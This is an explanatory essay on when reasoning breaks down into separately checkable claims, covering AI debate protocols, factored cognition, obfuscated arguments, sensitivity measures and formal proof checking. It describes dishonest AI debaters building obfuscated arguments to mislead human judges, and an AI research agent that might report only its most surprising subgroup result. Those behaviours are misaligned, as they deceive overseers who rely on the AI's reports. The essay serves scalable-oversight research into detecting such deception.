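# Which kinds of reasoning break down cleanly into claims that can be checked one at a time

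## What is a claim tree, and what would make one clean?

A claim tree shows how a conclusion is supported. The conclusion is the root. Below it are the claims that support it, each with its own supporting claims, down to the leaf claims, which somebody can check directly without breaking them down further. Lawyers and safety engineers have long set out arguments in similar ways. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have a newer reason to care about this method, because a person who cannot assess a whole long answer may still be able to assess one small step of it. How much this helps depends on the kind of reasoning. A mathematical proof already comes in steps, but it is far from obvious what the steps of a moral judgment would be.

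### A bridge as a tree

Hammersmith Bridge in west London is a Victorian suspension bridge whose chains bear on four cast-iron pedestals. The local council closed it to motor vehicles in April 2019, after a safety assessment revealed small fractures in the pedestals. It closed the bridge to everyone on 13 August 2020, when one of the fractures lengthened after a heatwave, according to the UK government's page on the *Hammersmith Bridge Taskforce*. In July 2021 Hammersmith & Fulham Council reopened it to pedestrians, cyclists and river traffic, and published a briefing note by David Crawley, the author of the bridge's safety case. The root of his argument is that the bridge is safe to reopen for these limited uses. Under it he puts five sub-claims:

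- Engineers can explain why the crack grew in August 2020.
- An independent check confirms their analysis of how the pedestals behave under load.
- Stresses left in the iron by the casting methods of the 1880s will not cause further cracking.
- The west pedestals are in the same condition as the east pedestals, which the engineers had analysed.
- A suspect joint in the north-west chain is in acceptable condition.

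The leaf claims are one level further down. Under the claim about the chain joint, for instance, there would probably be a measurement of wear or a photograph showing no fresh crack, either of which an inspector can check on the spot.

A tree also needs a combining rule, which determines whether a parent claim is true given which of its sub-claims are true. Crawley's rule is that all of them must be true. He reports that all five points were confirmed and concludes that together they allow the reopening. An argument with this rule is called conjunctive, and it fails if any step is false, although its conclusion may still be true. If the chain joint had turned out to be unsound, Crawley's case for reopening the bridge would have failed, but the bridge might still have held.

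### Debate and factored cognition

Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding good output, so they need a way to tell good output from bad. A computer can do this for a sum with a known answer or a program with a set of tests. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) considers a harder case, an AI agent that carries out a research project in the quantitative social sciences. The brief is open-ended, and the analysis involves many choices between plausible options. Some requirements are unstated, for example that the agent must not compute hundreds of subgroup statistics and then write its paper about the most surprising one. Even an expert would struggle to grade the finished paper as a whole. This is an instance of scalable oversight, the problem of supervising work that the supervisor could not do, or even fully follow.

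In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed setting one AI system against another. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and one agent's gain is the other's loss. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The paper treats this as an empirical question whose answer could differ between settings.

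"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which two agents debate where a judge should go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Neither agent mentions Bali's beaches or Alaska's pleasant summers. The full reason for the right answer is the entire tree of points and counterpoints, but a debate follows only one path through it. If both agents always choose their strongest reply, that path is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, a novice who cannot judge a move in the board game Go can learn something about the move by watching two strong players finish the game and counting the score.

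Irving and colleagues describe the gain using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Suppose the judge can do only computations whose length grows no faster than a power of the question's size. If a single agent proposes answers, the judge can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. With optimal play in a debate of suitable length, the same judge can settle every problem in the class PSPACE, which can be solved with a moderate amount of memory, however long the computation runs. They offer this only as an analogy, since human judges are not algorithms and no real system plays optimally.

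Factored cognition is a related idea that divides the work differently. The research group Ought framed it through a thought experiment in *Factored Cognition*. You have fifteen minutes at a computer to answer a question, and you may delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy also has fifteen minutes, but works so fast that you see its answers at once. Each copy then gets 100 assistants of its own, which makes 10,000 at the second level, and so on. The hypothesis is that hard thinking can be split in this way into "many small and mostly independent tasks", none of which requires a view of the whole. It is an open question which problems this method could not solve. Researchers have since applied the method to language models. In the "factored decomposition" of *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, a model writes sub-questions and then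 answers each one in a fresh context.

### Five tests

Both proposals need trees of a certain quality. Five questions bring out whether a given tree has it:

1. Can a judge check the leaf claims?
2. Can a judge assess each step without the others?
3. Is there an agreed combining rule?
4. How sensitive is the conclusion to a single error?
5. Does the tree cover everything that bears on the root?

Whether a leaf can be checked depends on who is checking. An inspector can measure a crack, but Stephen Cowan, the council leader who reopened Hammersmith Bridge, presented his decision as the advice of safety engineers. For a judge in his position, most leaf claims take the form "the engineers confirm this". Some leaves can't be checked by any judge. Irving and colleagues note that debating whether a coin landed heads or tails isn't useful if nobody ever reveals the coin.

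A check is local if it needs only the step in question and what that step cites. For example, one can compare the bridge's west pedestals with its east ones without redoing the stress analysis of either. Irving and colleagues give an extreme example in which the judge knows no category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics. Both debaters agree that the free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. The judge can then conclude that the free functor is unique without knowing what a functor is. Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about this, and the unease is justified, because nobody can say in advance how well people check inferences full of words they do not understand. They also imagine a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can follow only three at a time.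 In theory this limit does little harm, though a human judge may well make more mistakes. The deeper threat to local checking is holism, the view that a piece of evidence or a reason has force only in combination with others. If holism is true of some domain, even a careful judge cannot assess a step there by looking at it alone.

The parties have to agree on how the claims combine before the argument starts, or they will dispute the conclusion even after agreeing on every claim. The simplest rule is that all the claims must be true. Li and colleagues also consider a majority rule, under which a statistical assumption counts as justified if most of the correct published papers in the field support it. This kind of argument is cumulative, because many partial supports together establish the conclusion and it can survive the loss of a few. Real evidence seldom comes with such a clear rule.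 Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater could summarise all the evidence and the other could challenge any part of the summary. They think this works perfectly when the considerations simply add up, but they do not know whether it works in general. Where several weak pieces of evidence make a strong case, they would have debaters state their confidence in each piece, so that an opponent could attack a weak piece only if that confidence was overstated.

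Sensitivity concerns how few false sub-claims could overturn the root. Suppose Alice claims that a majority of 99 papers support her view. If she says that 66 do, at least 17 of those must fail before she loses her majority, but if she says that 50 do, one is enough. The two trees look alike and use the same rule, but a single honest mistake can overturn only the second. Fractional block sensitivity makes this comparison exact for any combining rule, and a tree that scores low on it is a stable decomposition. Li and colleagues think one should be very suspicious of an argument that depends on fuzzy human judgment at every step and could still be overturned by a single misjudgment. The case for the bridge is sensitive, since it required five successes out of five. Engineers can accept that because they can measure most of what they need to know, but it would be a bigger problem for a historian.

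The remaining requirement is coverage. Even if every leaf is true and the combining rule is sound, the conclusion may be wrong because the tree leaves something out. Crawley recognised this in his note for Hammersmith & Fulham Council. He wrote that, beyond his five points, the case depended on assuming that changes nobody could yet detect would not emerge rapidly. He added that this assumption would become less valid over time, because it rested on what the engineers understood at one moment, and concluded that the arrangement had to be temporary. The social-science agent's paper has the same problem in a less honest form, since every number in it could be correct while the discarded comparisons are left out. Debate is a partial remedy, because an opponent has a strong incentive to mention what the first speaker omitted, as Alice did with the passport, but it helps only if the opponent knows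 about the omission.

### Checkable answers, agreed answers and easy answers

An argument's final answer can be easy to check even if the argument doesn't break down well, and an argument can break down well even if its answer is hard to check directly. Once a lottery has been drawn, anyone can check whether a given number won, but before the draw no tree of claims favoured that number over any other. For the reverse case, Irving and colleagues consider the number of primes up to some large *x*, written π(*x*), where *x* = 2ⁿ. A computer can quickly test whether one number is prime, but with *n* = 100 there are about 10³⁰ numbers to test, so no judge could check the total directly. The judge can check it through a debate. Alice states π(*x*) and π(*x*/2), and the difference between them is the number of primes in the upper half. If her total is false, her count for at least one of the halves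 is false too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and after about 100 halvings they are arguing over a single number, which the judge tests. The combining rule is addition, so before that test the judge only has to add and subtract. In its later primer, Ought draws a matching distinction between training AI systems by supervising the steps of the reasoning and training them by supervising the final results.

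Expert agreement is also separate from whether a claim tree is clean. Two experienced doctors may agree at a glance that a child is seriously ill, even though neither can list observations from which a layman could reach the same verdict. In the case of Hammersmith Bridge, the parties disagreed even though a board of specialists was reviewing an explicit case for its safe operation while it was still shut to everyone. City AM's *Government report says Hammersmith Bridge may be safe to partially reopen* describes a government report that favoured partial reopening. It also quotes Cowan's reply that specialist engineers had warned of catastrophic failure and that the government would not accept legal responsibility for reopening. An explicit tree can show people where they differ, but it won't settle how much risk is acceptable or who should bear it.

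How hard a question is does not determine whether it has a clean claim tree. Most people can easily recognise a friend's voice on the telephone, but they could not break that recognition down into claims for a stranger to check. A proof of several thousand pages is very hard, yet it may consist entirely of small inferences. An easy question can also be broken down badly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, point out that a dishonest debater can split an easy question into sub-claims so hard that the opponent cannot find the false one, even when he knows there is one. Such an obfuscated argument has the form of a claim tree but gives the judge none of the benefits.

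### How much has to break down?

How strong a hypothesis we need about claim trees depends on who has to find the tree. In a comment on Abram Demski's forum post *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Rohin Shah separates two versions. On the strong version, a human faced with any question can either answer it correctly or break it into sub-questions and combine the answers to get the right result. On the weak version, every question with a correct answer has some tree in which a human can verify each leaf, and can verify each higher claim on the assumption that the claims below it are correct. The human then only has to recognise a good tree, not produce one. Shah argues that iterated amplification, a training method close to Ought's thought experiment, relies on the strong version, because a human does the splitting and recombining during training. Debate can rely on the weak version, but it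 must also assume that the debaters are powerful enough to find the tree.

Demski wanted to do without either. He assumed instead that every bad argument has an explanation of why it is bad, and that a human could understand this explanation if someone offered it. Debate might then protect a judge from bad arguments even where nobody could build a full tree for the right answer, though Demski expected this assumption to justify using debate on a smaller class of problems than PSPACE. Shah replied that a chain of objections and counter-objections is itself a tree of the weak kind, if the judge assumes that each objection is the best available. That is a large assumption, because a judge weaker than the debaters cannot check it. Obfuscated arguments are also a problem for Demski, because the explanation of the flaw exists but no debater can find it.

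Even the weak version is too strong if "correct" simply means "true", because the unrevealed coin did land one way or the other and no tree leads to that fact. A tree may also exist but be far too large to check in full. The tree for the prime count has as many leaves as there are numbers to test, and it is usable only because the debate follows a single short path to one leaf. A more modest hypothesis is that many useful questions have a tree of manageable size whose leaves a judge can check. This could easily hold for theorems but not for forecasts, so it has to be examined separately for each kind of reasoning.

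## When can a judge trust a tree after checking only part of it?

The judge in the prime-counting debate can trust Alice's total after testing a single number, because Bob always knows which half of a false count is wrong and steers the debate towards it. The judge doesn't have to guess which half to follow, as long as Alice's opponent can find the false step and wants to win.

Irving and colleagues use the same halving for any deterministic process that a computer can simulate one step at a time. Alice states the condition of a physical system after a million steps, and also after half a million. Bob picks the half that contains the mistake, Alice states the condition at its midpoint, and they repeat this. After about twenty rounds they disagree about only one step, which the judge works out himself. The process has to be deterministic because otherwise the midpoint would have no single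 correct condition.

The general result is called Debate = PSPACE, and counting turns shows where it comes from. If Alice speaks once, the judge can settle questions of the form "is there a solution?", because she can show him one. If Bob may reply, the judge can settle whether Alice has a statement that survives every possible reply. With a third turn, the judge can settle whether Alice has a statement for which she can answer every reply Bob might make. Each further turn adds another reply or answer to account for. When the number of turns may grow as some fixed power of the question's length, the questions that a debate can settle are exactly those in PSPACE. One example is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

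### How little the judge has to read

The judge sees only one path through the tree of possible debates, but even that can mean a lot of reading. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, asked how much of it the judge can skip. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits, from the question and the debate transcript together, that a judge must look up to be sure of the right verdict. For a question of *n* bits in PSPACE, they prove that this number grows only in proportion to log *n*. The proof uses a device called cross-examination, in which Alice does the judge's own work for him and Bob checks it:

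1. Write the judge's procedure for deciding the debate as a circuit, a network of *m* simple gates that each turn two bits into one.
2. Alice and Bob hold the debate as before.
3. Alice writes down the output of every gate in the circuit, ending with the verdict.
4. Bob either accepts this or names one gate whose output does not follow from its two inputs.
5. The judge reads Bob's message, which takes log₂ *m* bits, and looks up three more bits: the output and the two inputs of the gate that Bob named. If they do not fit together, Bob wins.

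If Alice's verdict is false, at least one gate must be wrong and Bob can name one, which he can't do if every gate is right. The judge therefore needs log₂ *m* + 3 lookups. Because the judge's procedure was reasonably short, *m* is at most some power of *n*, and its logarithm is at most a constant multiple of log *n*.

The judge cannot do much better than this. If he makes 10 yes-or-no lookups, his verdict can depend on at most about a thousand different bits, so he needs at least 20 lookups when every bit of a million-bit question matters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give "around 20 queries" as the practical meaning of their result, but that figure is the minimum. For a circuit of a trillion gates, the formula gives 43, which is still very few. Letting the judge choose his lookups at random does not help much.

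But the debaters have to do the rest of the work. Alice writes out every gate, and the definition doesn't limit the transcript's length. Debate = PSPACE and the query result both assume debaters with unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the false step. Cross-examination also requires the debaters to know the judge's circuit, which nobody knows for a human judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list opaque judges and debaters with limited computing power among their open problems.

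### Flaws that nobody can find

Debates between people had already shown what happens when Bob's powers are limited. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics questions before human judges who could not solve the questions themselves. Dishonest debaters found many tricks, and the experimenters found remedies for most of them. For example, they countered evasive answers by making both sides list their claims explicitly. They had no remedy for the obfuscated argument, which is certainly wrong somewhere, though neither debater has any idea where.

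Their simplest illustration asks whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes, has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater says it does, and runs a standard test that can recognise a composite number without finding its factors. She supports the test with a two-step proof that a certain lemma is true and that, if it is, the test is never wrong when it identifies a number as composite. The dishonest debater says it has no such factors, and also makes two claims. He picks some number *X* and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above *X*. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't reliably say which. If she could, she could repeat the process on smaller and smaller ranges until she had factored the number, which nobody knows how to do in a feasible time.

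The dishonest debater can keep splitting. After twenty rounds there are about a million ranges, and at most two of them contain a factor, so a range picked at random almost certainly contains none, just as he claims. He can also make the same complaint about the honest debater's proof, saying that one of its steps must be wrong but he doesn't know which. Barnes and Christiano do not think this particular trick would succeed. The honest debater could probably persuade the judge that checking her proof is far easier than factoring, so failing to find a mistake in the proof is good evidence that there is none.

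The physics questions were harder. They were about things like icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string, and as far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, every one of them allowed an obfuscated argument that looked like an honest one. Barnes and Christiano also give a general method for constructing such arguments. Someone defending a false claim *F* chooses a statement *A* that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both *A* and "if *A*, then *F*". Exactly one of these is false. If *A* is true, the conditional must be false, because *F* is false; if *A* is false, the conditional is automatically true. Each of the two can be defended in the same way using another uncertain statement, which gives four claims, again with exactly one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and any of them could be the false one.

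Barnes and Christiano also drew some honest arguments as trees, and these were long and conjunctive too. One tree had around 30 nodes with less than half of it expanded. A tree for an iceberg question had more than 20 nodes when only one branch had reached a leaf. The debaters' largest disagreement over any leaf was whether it was about 100% or 96% likely to be true. That difference decides the debate, because if each of 30 steps has a 96% chance of being true and errors are independent, the chance that all 30 are true is only 29%. At 99.9% each, it is 97%. The judge would have to tell these two levels of confidence apart on physics he barely understands, and Barnes and Christiano doubt that anyone could reasonably be so sure.

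The judge therefore hears the same dispute whether a complicated argument is honest or obfuscated. One debater says that errors are rare enough for the argument to hold, and the other says that it probably contains an error somewhere. Every step the judge checks will be correct if the argument is honest, and almost every step will be if it is obfuscated. He could tell the two apart by checking nearly every step, but then the debaters might as well write out their arguments in full without a debate. Asking whether the argument matches the debater's real reasons doesn't help either, because an honest expert may also have to replace her intuitions with a long explicit argument that a layman can follow.

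Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would expose its flaws. This is possible when the argument is small, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make its conclusion false.

### Measuring sensitivity

Li and colleagues measure robustness with a quantity from query complexity, the study of how many pieces of its input a procedure must look at. Suppose that Alice splits a claim into sub-claims and says which of them are true. A set of sub-claims is *sensitive* if the conclusion would change if she were wrong about exactly those. Each sub-claim *i* gets a weight *tᵢ* ≥ 0, and the weights in every sensitive set must add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total weight, Σ *tᵢ*, that meets these conditions.

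This number is roughly a count of the non-overlapping ways to overturn the conclusion, with fractions allowed. If Alice claims that 66 of the 99 papers support her, she loses her majority if any 17 of them fail. The smallest total therefore comes from giving each of the 66 a weight of 1/17 and the other papers a weight of 0, which adds up to 66/17, or about 4. If she claims only 50 supporting papers, the failure of any one could overturn the result, so each needs a weight of 1 and the total is 50. If her argument has 99 steps that must all be true, the total is 99.

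The differences multiply with every level of the tree. The last column of the table is for a three-level tree that uses the same kind of argument at each level.

| Alice's argument | Errors needed to overturn it | Fractional block sensitivity | Over three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support her, majority decides | 17 | about 4 | 4³ = 64 |
| 50 of 99 papers support her, majority decides | 1 | 50 | 50³ = 125,000 |
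| 99 steps, all must be true | 1 | 99 | 99³ = 970,299 |

Each of these trees has 970,299 leaves. In the conjunctive case, the figure in the last column equals the number of leaves, so there is no shortcut. With the 66 papers, that figure is about fifteen thousand times smaller.

### One round of a sensitive debate

A debate can use these numbers directly. The parties agree beforehand on a combining rule and on a limit for the sensitivity, which Li and colleagues write as ρ. Alice answers the question. In each round she splits the current claim into sub-claims and says which are true. She loses at once if her answers do not yield her claim under the rule. Bob then calculates the weights. If their total exceeds ρ, her argument is too sensitive and she loses. Otherwise he picks one sub-claim at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and the next round is about that sub-claim. At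 the bottom of the tree, the human judge decides whether Alice's last answer is right.

If Alice's claim is false, she must be wrong about some of its sub-claims. Correcting exactly those errors would reverse her conclusion, so they form a sensitive set, and their weights add up to at least 1. The total weight of all the sub-claims is at most ρ, so Bob picks one of her errors with a probability of at least 1/ρ. That sub-claim is also false, so the same argument applies at the next level. Over *d* levels, he catches her with a probability of at least 1/ρ*ᵈ*.

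With ρ = 4 and three levels, the guaranteed chance is 1 in 64. That is poor for a single debate, but about 300 repetitions raise it to 99%. For the conjunctive tree, the guarantee is 1 in 970,299, so checking every leaf would be quicker. Bob only needs to understand the argument well enough to see what depends on what, without knowing whether any sub-claim is true. In Debate = PSPACE, Bob has to find the error himself.

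Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better on the same tree, even if Bob is honest, he and the judge work as a single team, and they see the whole tree from the start. However the team spreads its checks over the leaves, some set of errors that would reverse the conclusion receives at most a 1/ρ*ᵈ* share of them. To be right nine times out of ten, the team needs at least 0.8 × ρ*ᵈ* checks, which comes to 51 for the tree of papers and about 776,000 for the conjunctive one. The figure of 20 lookups is lower because it leaves out the work Bob does to find the error, whereas these totals include his checks.

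The bound holds only if the leaf questions are all different and the checkers treat human judgment as a black box, seeing its answers but not how it reaches them. Some theorems about checking computations avoid such limits by using the exact definition of the computation. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anybody could do the same with human judgment, since that would more or less require reading its source code.

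Even without an opponent, how much a judge must check depends on how sensitive the result is to errors. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two AI systems of equal ability, one of which tells the truth, and that this may be unrealistic. In their protocols, a single AI system tries to convince the judge that it has correctly carried out a computation involving many human judgments. The judge can spot-check those judgments if the result would survive a small fraction of them being wrong, but he has to check them all if the result could depend on every one. The protocols require the result to survive errors wherever they occur, which calls for sampling the judgments evenly. If Bob picked at random from all 99 of Alice's papers, he would hit a false one about one time in six. His chance is one in four because he ignores the 33 papers she doesn't rely on.

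Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy, such as asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer, could make many tasks robust. This protects well against scattered mistakes but much less well against a determined liar. Suppose three people judge each step of a 99-step conjunctive argument. A single wrong answer can no longer overturn the conclusion, but two wrong answers about the same step still can. Checking one of the 297 answers at random would find one of those two less than 1% of the time.

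### What if Alice writes everything out?

Another way to get around obfuscation is to forbid Alice from leaving anything unexplained. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) proposes a protocol, doubly-efficient debate, based on this idea. Its motivating example is a long legal contract drafted by a language model. Such a contract is highly conjunctive, since one misplaced comma can cost millions. Alice writes out the full reasoning for it step by step, including her prediction of what a human would say wherever the reasoning calls for human judgment. Bob reads all of it and points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

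The judge does the same amount of work however long the contract is. The honest debater does only slightly more work than it takes to solve the problem, and she wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also extend the protocol to human judgments that vary, by having Alice predict the probability of each answer. The protocol covers every problem for which a person could check a solution through a long but feasible sequence of judgments. Probabilistically checkable proofs achieve something similar without an opponent when every step is exact, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the theorem behind them fails when the steps include human judgment treated as a black box.

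The weakness is the phrase "long but feasible". An AI system may answer a question quickly by using shortcuts learned from enormous amounts of data, and the version that a human could check might be far too long to write down. A companion post, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, considers the natural fix, in which Alice gives a short argument that relies on her own shortcuts and expands only the step that Bob challenges. But this brings obfuscation back, because she can include steps whose truth neither of them can determine.

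As a countermeasure in the RSA case, the post proposes that Bob choose two primes himself, multiply them and ask a fresh copy of Alice where the factors lie. If she claims to know that a range is empty when it contains one of his primes, he has caught her bluffing. This works only if Bob can make test questions whose answers he secretly knows, and Alice can't tell them from real ones. It fails for some puzzles the post describes, which are built on cryptographic functions, because making such a puzzle together with its solution is as hard as solving one.

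### Why true claims sometimes lose

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* describes a protocol in which Alice, the prover, splits her claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability. Alice then chooses a sub-claim for the next round and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. If she is right about the direction, she earns a reward proportional to his error. The protocol also rewards showing that his estimates in one round conflict with those in the round before. In the last round, the human judge supplies the answer. The protocol does not require Alice to write everything out or Bob to find the error.

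Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with 100 sub-claims, all of which must be true for the conclusion to hold. Exactly one is false, and nobody can find it. Bob can say that the conclusion is false and that each sub-claim has a 99% chance of being true. These judgments are consistent because he thinks one sub-claim is false but doesn't know which. Alice will almost certainly pick a true sub-claim, and can then show only that Bob's estimate was off by one percentage point. If she obfuscates again at the next level, she can show even less, so the obfuscated argument gains her almost nothing.

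If the conclusion and all 100 sub-claims are true, Bob can still give exactly the same figures, and an honest Alice can again show only that he was wrong by one percentage point. Her reward is then as small as the liar's. This is why Alice loses with a true claim if every breakdown she can produce is unstable. The protocol cannot distinguish her argument from an obfuscated one, and its designers preferred to reject both.

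With Alice's 66 papers, Bob can't hide in this way. To deny that a majority support her, he has to believe that at least 17 of the 66 fail, which means an average doubt of about 26% for each. An honest Alice picks one that he doubts at least that much and shows that he was wrong by a wide margin. Formally, if each sub-claim has at most some small probability p of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most probability ρp of being wrong. This condition is equivalent to a limit on fractional block sensitivity. Alice needs only one breakdown that meets it.

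The original 2025 preprint defined stability incorrectly, in terms of conditional probabilities, which led to an error in its main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and repaired the error, and became co-authors of the corrected version in July 2026. The corrected theorem guarantees honest answers on average over many questions, but not for each one. Its bound on Bob's computing effort grows exponentially with the number of sub-claims in a step, so the proof assumes that this number is small, and Alice could not put 99 papers into one step. The later protocol of Li and colleagues removes both restrictions, and makes honesty each debater's best policy whatever the other does. But it covers only the same class of problems, so true conclusions that have only unstable breakdowns still lose.

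The practical problem therefore remains open. In the physics debates, the honest arguments were also long and depended on every step being true, and the judge could not tell them from the dishonest ones. If both kinds of argument lose, the judge avoids the false conclusions but cannot learn the true ones. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* concedes that this can happen even when both debaters know the right answer. How much this matters is an empirical question. Obfuscated arguments may be hard to construct for most real questions. Honest debaters may also usually be able to find a more stable argument by looking for independent lines of evidence, which the people in the physics experiments perhaps did too little. But Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions have no justification that is small or robust enough.

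There may also be true conjunctive arguments that a better protocol could accept. A mathematician who reads the proof behind the primality test can quickly see whether a lemma is sound, so she would probably notice a false one. Nobody can quickly see whether a given range contains a factor of RSA-2048. The two arguments have the same combining rule, and sensitivity does not distinguish between them. A protocol that could detect whether the debaters would notice an error could accept the proof and still reject the argument about ranges. Li and colleagues leave open whether Bob's own ability to solve the problem could be used.

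### Chains and cables

In 1868 the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce wrote that philosophical reasoning should be like a cable, whose fibres may be very thin as long as they are numerous and closely connected, rather than a chain, which is no stronger than its weakest link. The chain corresponds to a conjunctive argument and the cable to a cumulative one. In the theory of debate, the distinction also affects how much a judge can learn from checking part of an argument. Somebody who checks a few links of a long chain learns little about whether it will hold. But if a cable can fail only when at least a quarter of its fibres are rotten, checking a few at random will probably reveal the danger.

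Unfortunately, chains are much easier to write as claim trees than cumulative arguments are. Anyone can list the steps a conclusion depends on and add that they must all be true. A cumulative argument needs a rule for how much support is enough, and the majority vote over published papers is a convenient simplification. Few scientists would give a careful trial of ten thousand patients and a hasty one of twenty one vote each. Once the parties start to argue about weights, they no longer have an agreed combining rule. So the arguments that do best on either the test of a clear rule or the test of sensitivity tend to fail the other.

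Low sensitivity lets the judge estimate how likely he is to hit an error if there are enough errors to matter, but it does not make the conclusion true. Seventeen papers may all be wrong because they rely on the same faulty data. Random checks will find one of them as easily as if they were wrong for separate reasons, but only if the judge can recognise the fault. If he shares the mistake, he will pass every paper he reads.

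A short chain is not much of a problem. The five-point case for reopening Hammersmith Bridge has a sensitivity of only 5 at the top level, and a careful reviewer could examine every point. If each point rested on evidence as robust as Alice's 66 papers, the sensitivity over two levels would be about 20. The problem is serious when a chain has hundreds of links and an expert must spend time inspecting each one. The length matters much less if a machine can inspect the links with almost no human effort. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests dividing the work accordingly, with machine-checked proofs for the mathematical claims and debate for the fuzzier ones. This would work best if every claim that needs human judgment rested on a cable.

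## How far does mathematical proof break down into checkable steps?

A formal proof is a claim tree in the strictest sense. Its author writes it in an artificial language with an exact grammar. The leaves are axioms and definitions, and each step must apply a rule from a fixed list. One rule, for example, is that *B* follows from *A* and "if *A*, then *B*". A reader can check a step by comparing its form with the rule, without knowing what *A* and *B* mean.

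Mathematicians rarely write like this. Here is an ordinary proof that the product of two neighbouring whole numbers is always even:

> One of the two numbers is even, and any multiple of an even number is even.

Most readers need nothing more, but the tree is longer. It defines "even" as equal to 2*k* for some whole number *k*, and "odd" as equal to 2*k* + 1.

- *n*(*n* + 1) is even for every whole number *n*.
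  - *n* is either even or odd. (Earlier theorem)
  - If *n* is even, then *n*(*n* + 1) is even.
    - *n* = 2*k* for some *k*. (Definition of "even")
    - So *n*(*n* + 1) = 2 × *k*(*n* + 1). (Substitution and regrouping)
  - If *n* is odd, then *n*(*n* + 1) is even.
    - *n* = 2*k* + 1 for some *k*. (Definition of "odd")
    - So *n* + 1 = 2(*k* + 1). (Arithmetic)
    - So *n*(*n* + 1) = 2 × *n*(*k* + 1). (Substitution and regrouping)

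The rule at the root is proof by cases, which needs all three branches. A reader can check the odd case without looking at the even one. A fully formal version would have more levels, because regrouping the factors relies on laws of multiplication that are themselves proved from the axioms.

### A small program to trust

A proof assistant is a program that checks formal proofs. In Lean, a widely used one, every statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. Checking a proof is therefore much like checking that a computer program never adds a number to a word. A small part of Lean called the kernel does this checking. The rest of the system, including the automation that searches for proofs, can have many bugs without doing much harm, because any proof it finds must still pass the kernel. For the same reason, it doesn't matter whether a proof comes from a professor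 or from an AI model that failed thousands of times first.

Authors can leave a gap in a Lean proof by writing "sorry" in place of a step. When OpenAI published Lean proofs of ten results in August 2026, the repository gave a "sorry" count of zero, meaning that no step was left unproven, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026). A reader also needs to check that the author has not added an extra axiom, since a contradictory one would make anything provable. After that, the reader has to trust only the standard axioms, the kernel and the hardware. Using a second, independently written checker reduces the reliance on any one kernel.

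A single wrong step can invalidate a formal proof, but this does no harm when a machine checks every step with negligible effort. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, that he had developed with the company's model Claude. The Lean version has about 17 million lines, and two organisations that maintain Lean and its library certified it within a day, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

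A human could not reliably check 17 million steps. If she has a 99.9% chance of judging each step correctly and her mistakes are independent, she has only about a 37% chance of checking 1,000 steps without a mistake. Over 17 million steps, she would make about 17,000 mistakes. Some would be false alarms, which would only waste time, but she could not honestly say that the proof was sound.

### Making errors easy to find

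In theory, a machine can check a formal proof without reading all of it. In 1992 Sanjeev Arora, Shmuel Safra and other computer scientists proved the PCP (probabilistically checkable proofs) theorem. It shows that one can rewrite any formal proof, at somewhat greater length, so that a checker needs to read only a fixed number of bits, however long the proof is. A correctly rewritten proof of a true claim always passes the check. A supposed proof of a false claim fails at least half the time, so its chance of passing ten repeated checks is less than one in a thousand.

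The method relies on the fact that two different polynomials of degree at most *d* agree in at most *d* places, just as two different straight lines cross at most once. Suppose a proof consists of 1,000 numbers. The prover finds the polynomial of degree at most 999 that passes through all of them and writes out a table of its values at 100,000 points, using remainders after division by a large prime to keep the numbers small. If he changes one of the original numbers, he gets a different polynomial, which agrees with the old one in at most 999 places, so more than 99% of the table changes.

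The prover also writes each inference, "this step follows from those", as an equation, and combines these equations into one that fails at almost every point if even a single step is invalid. The checker tests the combined equation at a random point. She must also test that the table comes from a polynomial of low degree, since a dishonest prover could fill it with anything. Further layers of encoding reduce the number of bits she reads to a constant.

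Human judgment doesn't fit this scheme. The rule must have a value at all 100,000 points, though most of them correspond to no step of the proof. A formula has a value at every point, but if the rule is "a sensible person finds this paragraph convincing", nobody can say how convincing she would find a weighted mixture of a thousand paragraphs. Li and colleagues note that the single-prover protocols of Chen, Kalai and Xi don't need robustness to errors if the judgments have algebraic structure of this kind, but there is little reason to expect human opinions to have it.

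### Proving the wrong statement

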